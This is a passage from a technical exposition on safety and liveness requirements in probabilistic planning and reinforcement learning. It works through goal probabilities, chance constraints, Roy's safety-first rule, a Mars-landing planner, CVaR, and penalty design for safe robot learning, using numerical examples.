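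The exact wording of the bound matters too. If "at most 0.5" becomes "less than 0.5", the safety property is neither safe nor live. Katoen and colleagues show this with a chain that moves to b with probability 0.4, moves to a state with no way to b with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of having reached b is 0.4 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three, and its limit is exactly 0.5. The chain therefore violates the requirement, but at every finite depth the probability is still below 0.5 and could remain there. (To show that the requirement is not liveness, the paper uses a tree that starts in a state where the probability is zero. That tree satisfies the requirement, so the example is a slip. A tree that starts in b works.)

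A probability of one also guarantees more for a safety requirement than for a liveness requirement. If the robot avoids collisions with probability one, then no possible run contains a collision, because any possible collision would come at the end of a finite path with positive probability. But a robot can arrive with probability one even if some possible runs never reach the target. The robot that pushed against a wall on the frozen lake had probability one of sliding onto its target, but an endless sequence of failed pushes was still possible.

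Splitting a mixed requirement into a safety half and a liveness half takes more care when it concerns probabilities than when it concerns single runs. Suppose the robot must arrive without having struck anyone in at least 95% of runs. The safety half is that, in at least 95% of runs, the robot strikes no one before it arrives, whether or not it ever arrives. For the liveness half, it is not enough to require that the robot arrives in at least 95% of runs. A robot that arrives after a collision in 5% of runs, gets lost without harming anyone in another 5%, and arrives without a collision in the remaining 90% would meet both halves but miss the original requirement. Katoen and colleagues instead construct a liveness half that a policy satisfies by either meeting the full requirement or violating the safety half.

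### From an objective to a requirement

All these definitions apply to requirements that a policy either meets or fails. "Maximise the probability of arriving" is an objective, which ranks policies, so it is neither a safety nor a liveness requirement until someone sets a required probability. Both of the robot's routes meet a requirement of 0.95, but only the short route meets 0.98.

An optimal policy satisfies one requirement of this kind, that the probability of reaching the goal is at least the best achievable value. This is a liveness property whatever that value is, and it might be 0.98 in one town and 0.4 in another. In this sense, maximising the probability of reaching a goal state means finding the strictest liveness requirement that any policy can meet in the MDP. A limit on collisions is a separate safety requirement, and an optimal policy may violate it, as the short route does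 for any limit below 5%.

### Deadlines and budgets

So far the robot has had unlimited time, but many of the targets in earlier sections have a deadline. The traveller's plane leaves at a fixed time, and Xu and Mannor's problem ends after T steps. Suppose the robot must arrive within 60 steps. If it has not arrived by then, no continuation helps, so "arrive within 60 steps" is a safety property under the definition Alpern and Schneider use. The probabilistic version is also a safety property, because the first 60 levels of the tree determine the probability of arriving in time.

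Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, treats this as a general problem for real-time systems. A response that comes eventually is a standard example of liveness, but a response within a certain time has "many characteristics of safety". He explains this by the fact that time moves forward by itself, and he defines safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. The condition matters if the states include a clock reading. In a sequence of states where the clock stays at 59 minutes forever, the robot never arrives, but the deadline never passes either. We have to exclude such sequences to ensure that every missed deadline shows up at a finite point.

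A target total can be a safety property even without a deadline. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, imagine a "ghost monitor" that watches a run step by step and keeps track of which final values are still possible. They call a quantity safe if the monitor can always reject a false claim that its value is at least v after finitely many steps. For values on an ordinary numerical scale, this is the same as saying that each requirement of the form "at least v" is a safety property. The answer depends on how the rewards add up:

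| Requirement on an endless run | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward of at least 100, with no negative rewards | Liveness | Later rewards can always make up the difference |
| Total cost of at most 5, with no negative costs | Safety | A breach is final once the total passes 5 |
| Discounted total of at least V, with bounded rewards | Safety | Later rewards eventually count for too little |
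| Long-run average of at least V | Liveness | No finite beginning affects the average |

The first and last rows assume that large enough rewards are available. Boker and colleagues prove the result for discounted sums and illustrate the result for averages with a computer system's waiting times. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 a step, for example, all the rewards after the first seven steps are together worth at most 4.78. A robot that has earned nothing by then can no longer reach a target of 5, so the monitor can reject the claim that it will.

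The factory manager's budget is therefore a safety requirement, and so is any target in a problem with a fixed number of steps, even though both have the form X ≥ V. Formally, a goal probability is about liveness for a robot or gambler with unlimited time, but not in much of the theory that Xu and Mannor developed.

But a deadline turns every requirement into a safety property. Even "the robot strikes at least one person within 60 steps" is one, because if the robot has struck no one by step 60, the violation is visible and permanent. The formal label is useful for monitoring and verifying a system because it describes when a violation becomes certain, but it does not describe whether the violation harms anyone. For a robot with a deadline, one has to go back to the informal question of whether a requirement is to achieve something good or to avoid something bad. Arriving within the hour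 is something good to achieve, even though it is formally a safety property.

### Roy's "safety first"

Economists have used the same objective since the 1950s and called it safety. A policy that maximises P(X ≥ V) also minimises P(X < V), which is the probability of disaster if the decision-maker counts falling short of V as a disaster.

A. D. Roy proposed this for investors in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952). Arzac's *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (1974) cites Roy for the idea of a survival level, below which an investor has to drastically change how he lives or does business, as in a bankruptcy. Roumasset's *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (2023) applies the idea to rice growers in the Philippines, whose threshold is an income that covers the needs of the household and the farm, including urgent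 debts. A family that falls below it may have to sell its water buffalo, and without the animal it may be unable to prepare the land and may lose the right to farm it. Roumasset defines safety as one minus the probability of falling below the threshold, which is a goal probability.

Whether this leads to cautious choices depends on the threshold. Suppose two funds have normally distributed final values. Fund A has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 10, and fund B has a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 15. The probability that a fund ends below a threshold d depends only on (mean − d)/(standard deviation), the number of standard deviations by which its mean exceeds d.

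| Level d | Chance of falling short, fund A | Chance of falling short, fund B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.7% | 11.5% | A |
| 110 | 69% | 55% | B |

At a level of 90, the investor picks the steadier fund. At 110, both funds will probably fall short, so the investor picks the more variable one, just as the gambler with bad odds stakes everything.

Roy's own rule excludes the second case. According to Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Roy minimised the probability of disaster subject to the constraint that expected final wealth be no lower than the disaster level. Neither fund meets this constraint when the disaster level is 110. Chiu and colleagues observe that people commonly drop the constraint, and study what happens when an investor can trade continuously. The problem then either becomes trivial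 or turns into one of reaching a target, for which the best strategy relies heavily on borrowed money. For example, an investor with 100 in cash can avoid ending below 90 by keeping the cash, but has to take risks to have a chance of reaching 110.

Such risks can be reasonable for someone who is already in trouble. Suppose a farmer needs an income of 100, the traditional method always yields 90, and a new method yields 130 with probability 0.6 and 60 otherwise. The traditional method is certain to fall short, so the new one is safer in Roumasset's sense, although its income varies. Roumasset makes this point against the common belief that poor farmers avoid modern techniques because they fear losses. Under his own two-stage rule, once the risk is acceptable, the farmer maximises expected profit and gives up none of it for extra safety.

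Arzac finds the same reversal in a related rule, under which an investor maximises expected wealth minus a fixed penalty for ending below the survival level. Suppose that level is 10. An investor with 12 refuses to toss a fair coin for 3, because a loss would leave only 9. An investor with 8 accepts a toss for 2, because a win would bring the total to 10. The economist Harry Markowitz thought this risk-taking below the survival level was a limitation of the rule. Arzac replied that taking a risk may be better than no change for people living below subsistence, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

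Roy's criterion does show that maximising the probability of reaching a goal can be a way to avoid harm, but only if the decision-maker chooses V so that falling short of it is that harm. For the delivery robot, falling short means a missing parcel, and X does not include the injury to the pedestrian. If success meant striking no one, the planner would send the robot by the long route or leave it in the depot.

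### When harm prevents success

Collisions barely lower the robot's goal probability because it usually drives on. Suppose instead that it must abandon the delivery after any collision. Harm and success can then never occur in the same run, so all harmful runs are among the failures. If the goal probability is q,

P(harm) ≤ 1 − q.

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would cause harm in at most 5% of runs. The new rule also changes the planner's choice. On the short route, the 4% of runs in which the robot used to arrive after a collision now count as failures, so the goal probability drops from 0.98 to 0.94. The long route, at 0.95, is now better.

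A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal will often protect the robot, since a wrecked robot can't complete the delivery. The robot on the frozen lake avoided the holes for the same reason. The planner has no such reason to protect a pedestrian unless hitting one would interfere with the delivery.

Between these extremes, harm may prevent success only some of the time. If a harmful run fails with probability r, then the runs that are both harmful and unsuccessful have a probability of r · P(harm), which cannot exceed 1 − q. Dividing by r gives

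P(harm) ≤ (1 − q)/r.

In the original example, one collision in five on the short route prevents the robot from arriving, so r is 0.2 and the bound is 0.02/0.2, or 10%. The true figure is 5%. If only one collision in fifty prevented arrival, the bound would be a trivial 100%.

Even when any harm makes the delivery fail, the planner does not minimise harm. Suppose a third route lets the robot arrive in 97% of runs, but it strikes someone in the other 3%. Every collision ends the delivery, so the bound holds. The planner chooses this route over the long one because 0.97 is higher than 0.95. This lowers the bound on harm from 5% to 3% but raises the actual probability of harm from zero to 3%. The long route fails more often, but only because the battery runs flat, which the planner counts the same as a collision.

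The bound also applies to each run separately. At a goal probability of 0.97, it allows an average of up to 300 collisions in 10,000 deliveries. For the gambler whose best chance of success was 0.4, a similar bound would allow harm in 60% of runs.

The objections limit what one can say about the goal probability in general, because its formal class changes with a deadline or with the sign of the rewards, and because maximising it does restrain harm when harm counts as failure or leads to it. In other cases, maximising it rules out no event that can happen in a successful run. The robot on the short route could strike someone in every run, including the 98% in which it arrives, and the planner would still prefer that route to the long one.

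The objective also does not limit how bad a failure can be, as in the run of the two-step game that ended at −3. The robot on the long route would still have a goal probability of 0.95 if it rolled into traffic whenever its battery failed.

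## A spacecraft landing with a limit on the chance of failure

The planner that sends the delivery robot through the busy square maximises its chance of arriving and ignores everything else. Engineers often decide what chance of success they need, then optimise something else. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether its probability of landing safely was above a threshold, and corrected its course if necessary. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

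This kind of requirement is called a chance constraint. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints into optimisation in 1959, and by the 1970s hydrologists were using them to plan water releases from reservoirs.

### A required chance of reaching the target

Xu and Mannor define the chance-constrained MDP as

maximise E[X] subject to P(X ≥ V) ≥ α,

where α is the required probability. In their two-step game, always taking action a has a mean of 0 and a goal probability of 0.5, while taking b only after a loss has a mean of −0.25 and a goal probability of 0.75.

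Suppose α is 0.6. Of the four deterministic policies, only "b only after a loss" meets the constraint. Its goal probability is 0.75, which is higher than required, and its mean reward is −0.25, compared with 0 for "always a". The decision-maker can raise the mean by tossing a biased coin before the game, then playing "b only after a loss" with probability 0.4 and "always a" otherwise. The goal probability is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the mean is 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.1.

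Randomising between policies cannot raise the highest achievable goal probability, but it helps here because both the goal probability and the mean reward matter. One policy has the higher mean reward and the other more than meets the probability constraint, so a mixture can meet the constraint exactly while keeping the mean reward as high as possible.

To find the best mixture in general, Xu and Mannor use the same augmented states as before, but attach a pair of rewards to the last step. The first is the total C, and the second is 1 if C ≥ V and 0 otherwise. Their averages are the mean and the goal probability. The problem then becomes a linear program, in which one maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear conditions. Each unknown is the probability that the process reaches a particular augmented state and the decision-maker takes a particular action there. In the game, let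 x₁ and x₂ be these probabilities for a and b after a gain, and y₁ and y₂ the same after a loss:

maximise x₁ + 0.5x₂ − y₁ − 1.5y₂

subject to x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, y₁ + y₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5y₂ ≥ 0.6,

with no unknown below zero. The weights in the first line are average final totals. For example, b after a loss leads to 0 or −3, which average −1.5. The solution is x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0, y₁ = 0.3 and y₂ = 0.2. After a gain the decision-maker takes a, and after a loss takes b with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This is the same mixture as before, except that the decision-maker tosses the coin only after a loss. With a single chance constraint, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one augmented state. Solving the program takes time polynomial in the number of augmented states, so the method is again pseudo-polynomial.

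The chance of success is 0.6 only before the coin toss. Afterwards, it is either 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which policy the coin selected. These average out to 0.6 over many games, but someone who plays once and insists on a 60% chance could reasonably object if the coin selects "always a".

A requirement of 0.8 would be infeasible, since no policy succeeds more than 75% of the time. Even deciding whether a requirement is feasible is NP-hard, because it is the same question that Xu and Mannor derived from the knapsack problem. The constraint also doesn't limit the size of a loss. Under the mixture, a total of −3 still occurs with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

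Xu and Mannor's constraint applies to the final total, so a run can recover from a bad start. Engineers more often want to limit the chance of ever entering a failure state. Suppose a run of the game fails permanently as soon as the total drops below zero. Half of all runs then fail at the first step, so even a required success probability of 0.6 is infeasible.

### Choosing where to land

Ono and colleagues study this second kind of constraint. Their planner minimises the expected total cost, subject to

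P(the state stays in the permitted region at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the allowed risk. Such a constraint is "joint" because it covers all the steps together. A separate limit for each step is much weaker. If a mission has 50 steps and each carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 39%. Many controllers plan only a few steps ahead and repeat the calculation as they go, which makes a limit on the whole mission hard to enforce. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) reports finding no controller of this type with a rigorous guarantee for the whole mission.

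The main test case is a simulated landing on Mars. When the rover Curiosity landed in 2012, its descent took seven minutes, while a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could steer it. An onboard computer can instead look up each correction in a policy that engineers have computed in advance. The state in the simulation is the point where the lander would touch down if it made no further corrections. The lander can move this point in three stages, each followed by a random error:

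| Stage | Largest correction | Random error (three standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting during entry | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
| Hazard avoidance | 6 m | 2 m |

The landing area is a square of real Martian terrain, two kilometres on each side. A grid with one-metre spacing divides it into four million possible landing points. The planner has to avoid rocks and steep slopes while minimising the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a set number of the nine science targets. Landing close to the targets shortens the drive, but there may be more rocks there.

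### From a joint risk to a sum

Dynamic programming works backwards by adding up the costs of individual steps. The chance of failing at some point in the run isn't a sum of this kind, so Ono and colleagues replace it with one that is at least as large:

P(failure at some step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step N).

This inequality is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The sum on the right is the expected number of failed steps. If the planner keeps this sum at or below Δ, the true risk is also at most Δ. The method is conservative because it may reject a policy whose true risk is within the limit.

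Adding the risks gives the exact chance of failure when no run can count as a failure more than once. The delivery robot's chances of having its first collision at each of three crossings are 2%, 2% and 1%. A run has at most one first collision, so the total risk is exactly 5%. If a robot faces two independent risks of 5%, the sum is 10% but the chance of at least one failure is 9.75%, because the sum counts the 0.25% of runs with two failures twice.

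The error is much larger when failures persist. If a rover enters a forbidden area in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps, the sum is 10%. A planner can avoid this by recording in the state whether the run has already failed, and counting only the first failure. The sum is then exact, but the model may need up to twice as many states.

A lander can hit a rock only at touchdown. If the planner checks the terrain only then, the sum has a single term and the union bound is exact.

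### A price for failure

The planner still has to respect the limit on the sum. Ono and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ for each failure, and minimise

expected cost + λ × expected number of failures.

For a given λ, this is an ordinary MDP. Raising λ never increases the risk of the resulting policy, so the algorithm can search for the right price:

1. It sets λ to zero. If the cheapest policy is already safe enough, the search is over.
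2. It minimises the risk alone. If even the lowest sum is above Δ, the constraint on the sum has no solution.
3. It finds one price that is too low and one that is high enough, and repeatedly narrows the interval between them. It returns the policy for the upper end, which satisfies the constraint.

The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. The multiplier plays the same role as the penalty D that Kolobov and colleagues assign to failure. Their method requires someone to choose the penalty and accept whatever probability of failure results, whereas here the algorithm finds the penalty from the probability the engineer chooses.

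For the Mars landing, the results were:

| Allowed risk | Price λ | Risk of the chosen policy | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

With an allowed risk of 1%, the lander aims for a point near a science target labelled D. Under the stricter limits it aims near another target, E, which has fewer obstacles around it but leaves the rover farther to drive. Reducing the allowed risk by a factor of 100 adds less than eight metres to the expected drive.

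In the second row, the policy uses only about a sixth of its allowed risk. When λ passes 800, the best aiming point jumps from D to E and the risk drops suddenly, so no value of λ produces a risk of exactly 0.1%. The two-step game has a similar jump. If each success earns a bonus of λ, "always a" is best when λ is below 1 and "b only after a loss" is best when it is above 1, so the goal probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.75. The coin toss can achieve the probabilities in between, and it could also achieve a risk of exactly 0.1% in the landing problem. Multiplying the unused risk of 0.084% by a λ of 801 metres shows that this would save at most 0.67 metres of driving, which is too little for most mission planners to choose a landing site by coin toss.

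The 725-metre figure is the rate at which expected driving would fall if the engineers allowed slightly more risk, not a measure of how bad it would be to lose the spacecraft. Even as a rate, it may be misleading. The paper's cost map shows the hazards as flat areas with a cost of λ, which suggests that the planner counts no driving after a failed landing. If so, each crash removes about 640 metres of driving from the total. The average drive after a successful landing would then be about 644 metres at the 1% limit and 646 metres at the 0.01% limit, so most of the eight-metre difference in expected driving would come from counting failed landings as zero.

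*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw in minimising cost under a joint chance constraint. In its example, one action costs nothing and always leads to failure, while another costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required chance of safety is 0.4, the solution with the lowest average cost takes the second action with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails deliberately, for an average cost of 0.8. The paper removes this incentive by optimising over safe runs only. Every safe run in the example costs 1, so failing deliberately no longer lowers the average.

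### The cost of caution

Ono and colleagues measured how conservative their method is on a different problem, in which a vehicle crosses a 100 × 100 grid with rectangular obstacles in 50 steps. The vehicle's position is uncertain after every move, and it can be inside an obstacle at more than one step, so the union bound is no longer exact. They simulated each policy 10,000 times:

| Allowed risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
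|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all steps | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Failures in simulation | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The gap between the allowed risk and the sum comes from jumps like the one between D and E, and from stopping the search early. The gap between the sum and the simulated failures comes from the union bound. Both gaps are modest, although the final 0.06% represents only about six failures, too few to show how much the bound overestimates the risk at that level. If failures at different steps are independent, the overestimate is of the order of Δ², so it shrinks quickly as the limit becomes stricter.

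The extra safety makes the routes longer. On one map, the planned path goes through a narrow gap between obstacles when the allowed risk is 10%, and through a wider gap at 1% and 0.1%. At 0.01%, it takes a longer way round. Over 100 random maps, the average planned path was 82.6 units long at 1% and 87.2 at 0.01%.

For the Mars landing, the algorithm took about three minutes on average over 40 random arrangements of the science targets, on a computer with 2 GB of memory. Ono and colleagues also tested a one-stage version, where they could find the best policy by trying all four million aiming points. In 100 trials, the algorithm's extra cost never exceeded their theoretical limit, and in 24 of them it found the best policy exactly.

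They also used the method to compare mission designs. A lander can reach the Moon by a slow route that uses less fuel and sometimes allows a steeper arrival, which shrinks the area of likely landing points. With an allowed risk of 10% and a journey of at most ten days, the best arrival angle was 40 degrees and the expected drive after landing was 676.5 metres. With up to 100 days, an angle of 73 degrees became available and the expected drive fell to 648.5 metres.

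All these results assume that the planner knows the probabilities. The simulated errors follow a normal distribution, and the planner treats its hazard map as correct, although in practice people usually have to identify hazards by hand from orbital images. A computed risk of 0.0094% depends on the far tail of the assumed distribution, where a small mistake in the model can affect the result more than the union bound does. Ono and colleagues leave tests with other distributions and more complex motion to future work.

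Other researchers have extended the approach to larger or less predictable missions. *Vulcan* (2018) replaces an exhaustive calculation with a tree search that examines only some of the possible futures. The search was tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming, and its policies were on average a few percent worse than the best. It solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes. Kelly (2024) considers a solar-powered rover exploring permanently shadowed regions near the Moon's south pole. The plan has to allow for delays from recurring faults because the sunlight the rover depends on keeps moving.

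### Limits on expected cost

Researchers who add constraints to an MDP usually limit an expected cost instead of a probability. If a scratch on the rover has a cost of 1 and losing the rover has a cost of 100, then a certain scratch and a 1% chance of losing the rover have the same expected cost. A chance constraint that allows a cost above 10 in at most 0.5% of runs would permit the scratch but not the 1% chance of losing the rover.

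The chance constraint has the opposite weakness. It does not distinguish a 1% chance of a cost of 100 from a 1% chance of a cost of a million, whereas an expected cost does.

A limit on expected cost can also enforce a limit on probability, but only if someone designs the cost for that purpose. If costs are never negative and their average is at most d, the chance of a cost of c or more is at most d/c. With d = 1, costs of 10 or more occur in at most 10% of runs, and costs of 100 or more in at most 1%. Ono and colleagues' method is a special case. They assign a cost of 1 to each failed step and limit the average to Δ, so the chance of any failure is also at most Δ.

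### Quantiles and the worst quarter

A chance constraint is also a constraint on a quantile. Let Q be the highest total that a policy reaches with probability at least α. Then P(X ≥ V) is at least α exactly when Q is at least V. In the two-step game with α = 0.6, always taking a gives Q = −1 and the mixture gives Q = 0.

Xia and Pan define the quantile slightly differently, as the lowest total such that at least a stated share of runs end at or below it. The two definitions give different values only when exactly that share of runs end at or below some total. Exactly 40% of the mixture's runs end at −1 or lower, so its 40% quantile is −1 by their definition instead of 0.

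A deterministic policy can always achieve the best quantile, because there is only one score to maximise. In tests on random problems where the target applied to the reward from a single step, Xia and Pan's algorithm took 12 seconds with 100 states and 100 actions, compared with 26 minutes for checking every possible target. With 1,000 of each, it took 22 minutes, while checking every target would have taken an estimated 103 days. For total rewards over a fixed number of steps, the algorithm was about as fast as an earlier method, but its speed varied much less from one problem to the next.

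Xia and Pan also applied the algorithm to a small electricity network with wind power and a battery, modelled with 1,116 states. The reward is the power that the network sells, with purchases counted as negative. The best achievable 10% quantile was −1.6, so under any policy the network has to buy at least 1.6 units at least a tenth of the time. The best 90% quantile was +0.6. Xia and Pan use the 90% quantile to measure the network's independence, which is a strange choice because it depends only on how much power the network sells in its best tenth of periods. A network could score well on it while buying heavily the rest of the time.

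A quantile marks the edge of the bad outcomes but does not register how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average over a stated worst fraction of runs. The following table applies it to the worst quarter of runs in the two-step game:

| Policy | Mean | Goal probability | Q (α = 0.6) | Average of worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
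| Mixture | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.8 |
| b only after a loss | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |

The policy with the highest goal probability has the worst CVaR. If its worst total were −1,000 instead of −3, its goal probability and quantile would stay the same, but the average of its worst quarter of runs would fall to −1,000. A decision-maker can also limit CVaR alongside a chance constraint. For example, if the worst quarter of runs must average at least −1.5, the decision-maker can play "b only after a loss" with probability at most 0.25. The goal probability is then at most 0.5625, so no policy can meet both this limit and a required goal probability of 0.6.

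The appropriate measure depends on how much the failures vary in severity. For a lander, one crash is about as bad as another, so a limit on the probability of a crash covers most of what the engineers need. For repair bills or financial losses, a limit on probability alone does not distinguish a small shortfall from bankruptcy.

### Robots that learn under a limit

Ono and colleagues' planner calculates risk from known probabilities, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to estimate it from practice runs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) states the problem for an agent that does not know how its actions change the state. The agent must keep its total discounted cost within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. As in Xu and Mannor's method, its policy can depend on the run so far as well as the current state.

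Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot and a small drone under limits of this kind. The requirement is that the robot stay within a set of safe states for a whole ten-second run with probability at least 1 − δ:

| Task | Condition at every step | Allowed risk δ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, weight over the feet | 10% | 520 million |
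| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
| Flying | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% | 790 million |

The policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters a little after each batch of simulated practice. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes each proposed change from the reward alone. Mestres and colleagues' method then estimates how the change would affect the constraint. If the estimate is acceptable, the method makes the proposed change. If not, it makes the closest acceptable change or, if there is none, changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the violation.

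They prove that if the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with high probability every later policy satisfies it to within a margin. The margin shrinks with more practice runs and less biased estimates. The chance that this guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of policy changes. With 1,000 changes and a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure for each, the guarantee holds with probability at least 99%. This chance of failure is separate from δ, the share of runs in which a policy may violate the condition even when the guarantee holds.

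Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions. The number of practice runs the theorem requires grows with the number of parameters in the network, and the networks have many thousands. The researchers also have no tight limits on the bias of their estimates.

Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall when the robots trained directly on the probability of staying safe, because that signal is a single yes or no for the whole run. They instead counted the unsafe steps and relied on the union bound, as Ono and colleagues did. With δ = 0.1, a humanoid robot may average at most 0.1 unsafe steps per 500-step run. This can be far stricter than the original requirement. If a violation typically lasts a second, or 50 steps, the robot can have one in only 0.2% of runs instead of 10%.

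A discount factor of 0.99, by contrast, weakens the guarantee, because it gives an unsafe final step less than 1% of the weight of an unsafe first step. Mestres and colleagues prove a limit on this effect, but for runs of 500 steps the limit multiplies the allowed risk by about 30. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of a violation is then 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Their program may do better than this bound, because it estimates the cost over short stretches of 24 or 32 steps, in which the discount has little effect.

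In simulation, the method earned similar rewards to plain PPO and violated the constraints in far fewer runs. In the humanoid tasks, plain PPO received no penalty for violations. Mestres and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. On the squatting task, their method was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation, an established way of handling constraints. It was also safer than a version of PPO that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, and earned nearly the same reward.

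PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states did about as well as the new method when the penalty was the right size. That size varied from task to task, and Mestres and colleagues know of no way to choose it in advance. For the drone, they penalised PPO for coming too close to an obstacle, but it still produced more violations in exchange for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

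The trained policies also worked on real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that moved towards it. These demonstrations show that the behaviour carries over from the simulator, but not that the real drone violates its limits in at most 5% of runs. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take 59 independent test flights without a violation.

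## A robot that must arrive and must not crash

A drone can satisfy any limit on collisions by never taking off, but most robots also have to reach a destination. In a reach-avoid problem, a run succeeds if it reaches a goal state without first entering a forbidden one. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, and should use as little battery as possible.

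The requirement combines a liveness demand (the vehicle eventually reaches the dock) with a safety demand (it hits no one before then). A planner that knows the model can compute the highest reach-avoid probability the same way as P* on the frozen lake, giving the goal a value of 1 and treating every forbidden state as a dead end with a value of 0. The delivery robot then takes the long route, as it did when any collision ended the delivery, but a collision still counts as no worse than a flat battery. Designers who want more control over safety can include it in the reward or the value function, or remove dangerous actions from the robot's options.

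### When no penalty is large enough

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which this fails. A robot can reach its goal by a direct route, on which it always bumps into a table once, or it can take a detour. With probability 1 − p the detour leads to the goal without a bump, but with probability p the robot slips into another bad state and stays there forever. If the robot must arrive without entering a bad state, it should take the detour whenever p is below 1, because the direct route always includes a bump.

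Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state incurs a penalty of r, and the discount factor is 0.8. The direct way incurs one penalty. After a slip, the robot incurs a penalty at every step, and with discounting these add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 penalties. The detour therefore costs 5p penalties on average, and it also loses the goal reward with probability p. It has the higher expected reward only if

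r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 satisfies this condition, but at p = 0.3 none does, because the robot then incurs 1.5 penalties on average on the detour and only one on the direct way. Raising r therefore makes the detour look worse.

Littman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no reward function gives the right incentive unless it rewards the robot for bumping into things. If a designer penalised only the bump on the direct way, by more than 0.24, the robot would take the detour. But the designer would have to know the environment and the right answer beforehand. The example does show that a uniform penalty for bad states can work in one environment and fail in another that differs only in how slippery it is.

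The problem arises because expected reward depends on the expected number of visits to bad states, while the designer cares about the probability of having none. Littman and colleagues solve it by adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has already visited a bad state. The robot is then penalised only for its first visit, and at p = 0.3 any penalty above about 0.34 makes it take the detour.

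### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask how large a penalty must be when every forbidden state ends the run. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in a forbidden state. The best policy is safe if the penalty is larger than

(R_max − R_min) × D/C.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to the end of a run, over all starting states and policies. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. It is the smallest amount by which an unsafe policy raises the chance of a bad ending, measured at the state where the difference is greatest. (The paper's definition compares all pairs of policies, which would make C zero whenever two of them are equally safe.)

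Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, no policy takes more than 60 steps on average, and every unsafe policy crashes at least 5 percentage points more often than the safest one. The crash penalty must then exceed 60/0.05 = 1,200. An unsafe policy can save at most 60 steps, and at a penalty of 1,200 its extra crashes reduce the expected reward by at least 0.05 × 1,200 = 60. Kolobov and colleagues had no such formula for their penalty.

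Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy, whatever the ordinary rewards are. This cannot be right, because a robot whose safest road is also the quickest will take it even with no penalty. In their test problem, a smaller penalty based on C alone was sometimes enough.

The formula is consistent with the table example because it applies to a different kind of problem, one with no discounting, where forbidden states end the run, every policy under consideration eventually finishes, and the robot's actions make some difference to safety. In the example, the robot bumps into the table and carries on, or stays in a bad state forever. If both bad states ended the run, the direct route would never reach the goal, and the robot would prefer the detour at any penalty, even zero.

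A penalty can be large enough to keep a robot safe even when rewards are discounted. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), a robot that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives the penalty at every step. An unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps, while a safe action leaves the robot able to avoid unsafe states permanently. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a penalty above 1/γ^H − 1 per step is enough. For H = 10, that is about 0.11 at γ = 0.99 and about 8.3 at γ = 0.8. The robot with the table has no action that is certain to be safe, so this result does not apply to it either.

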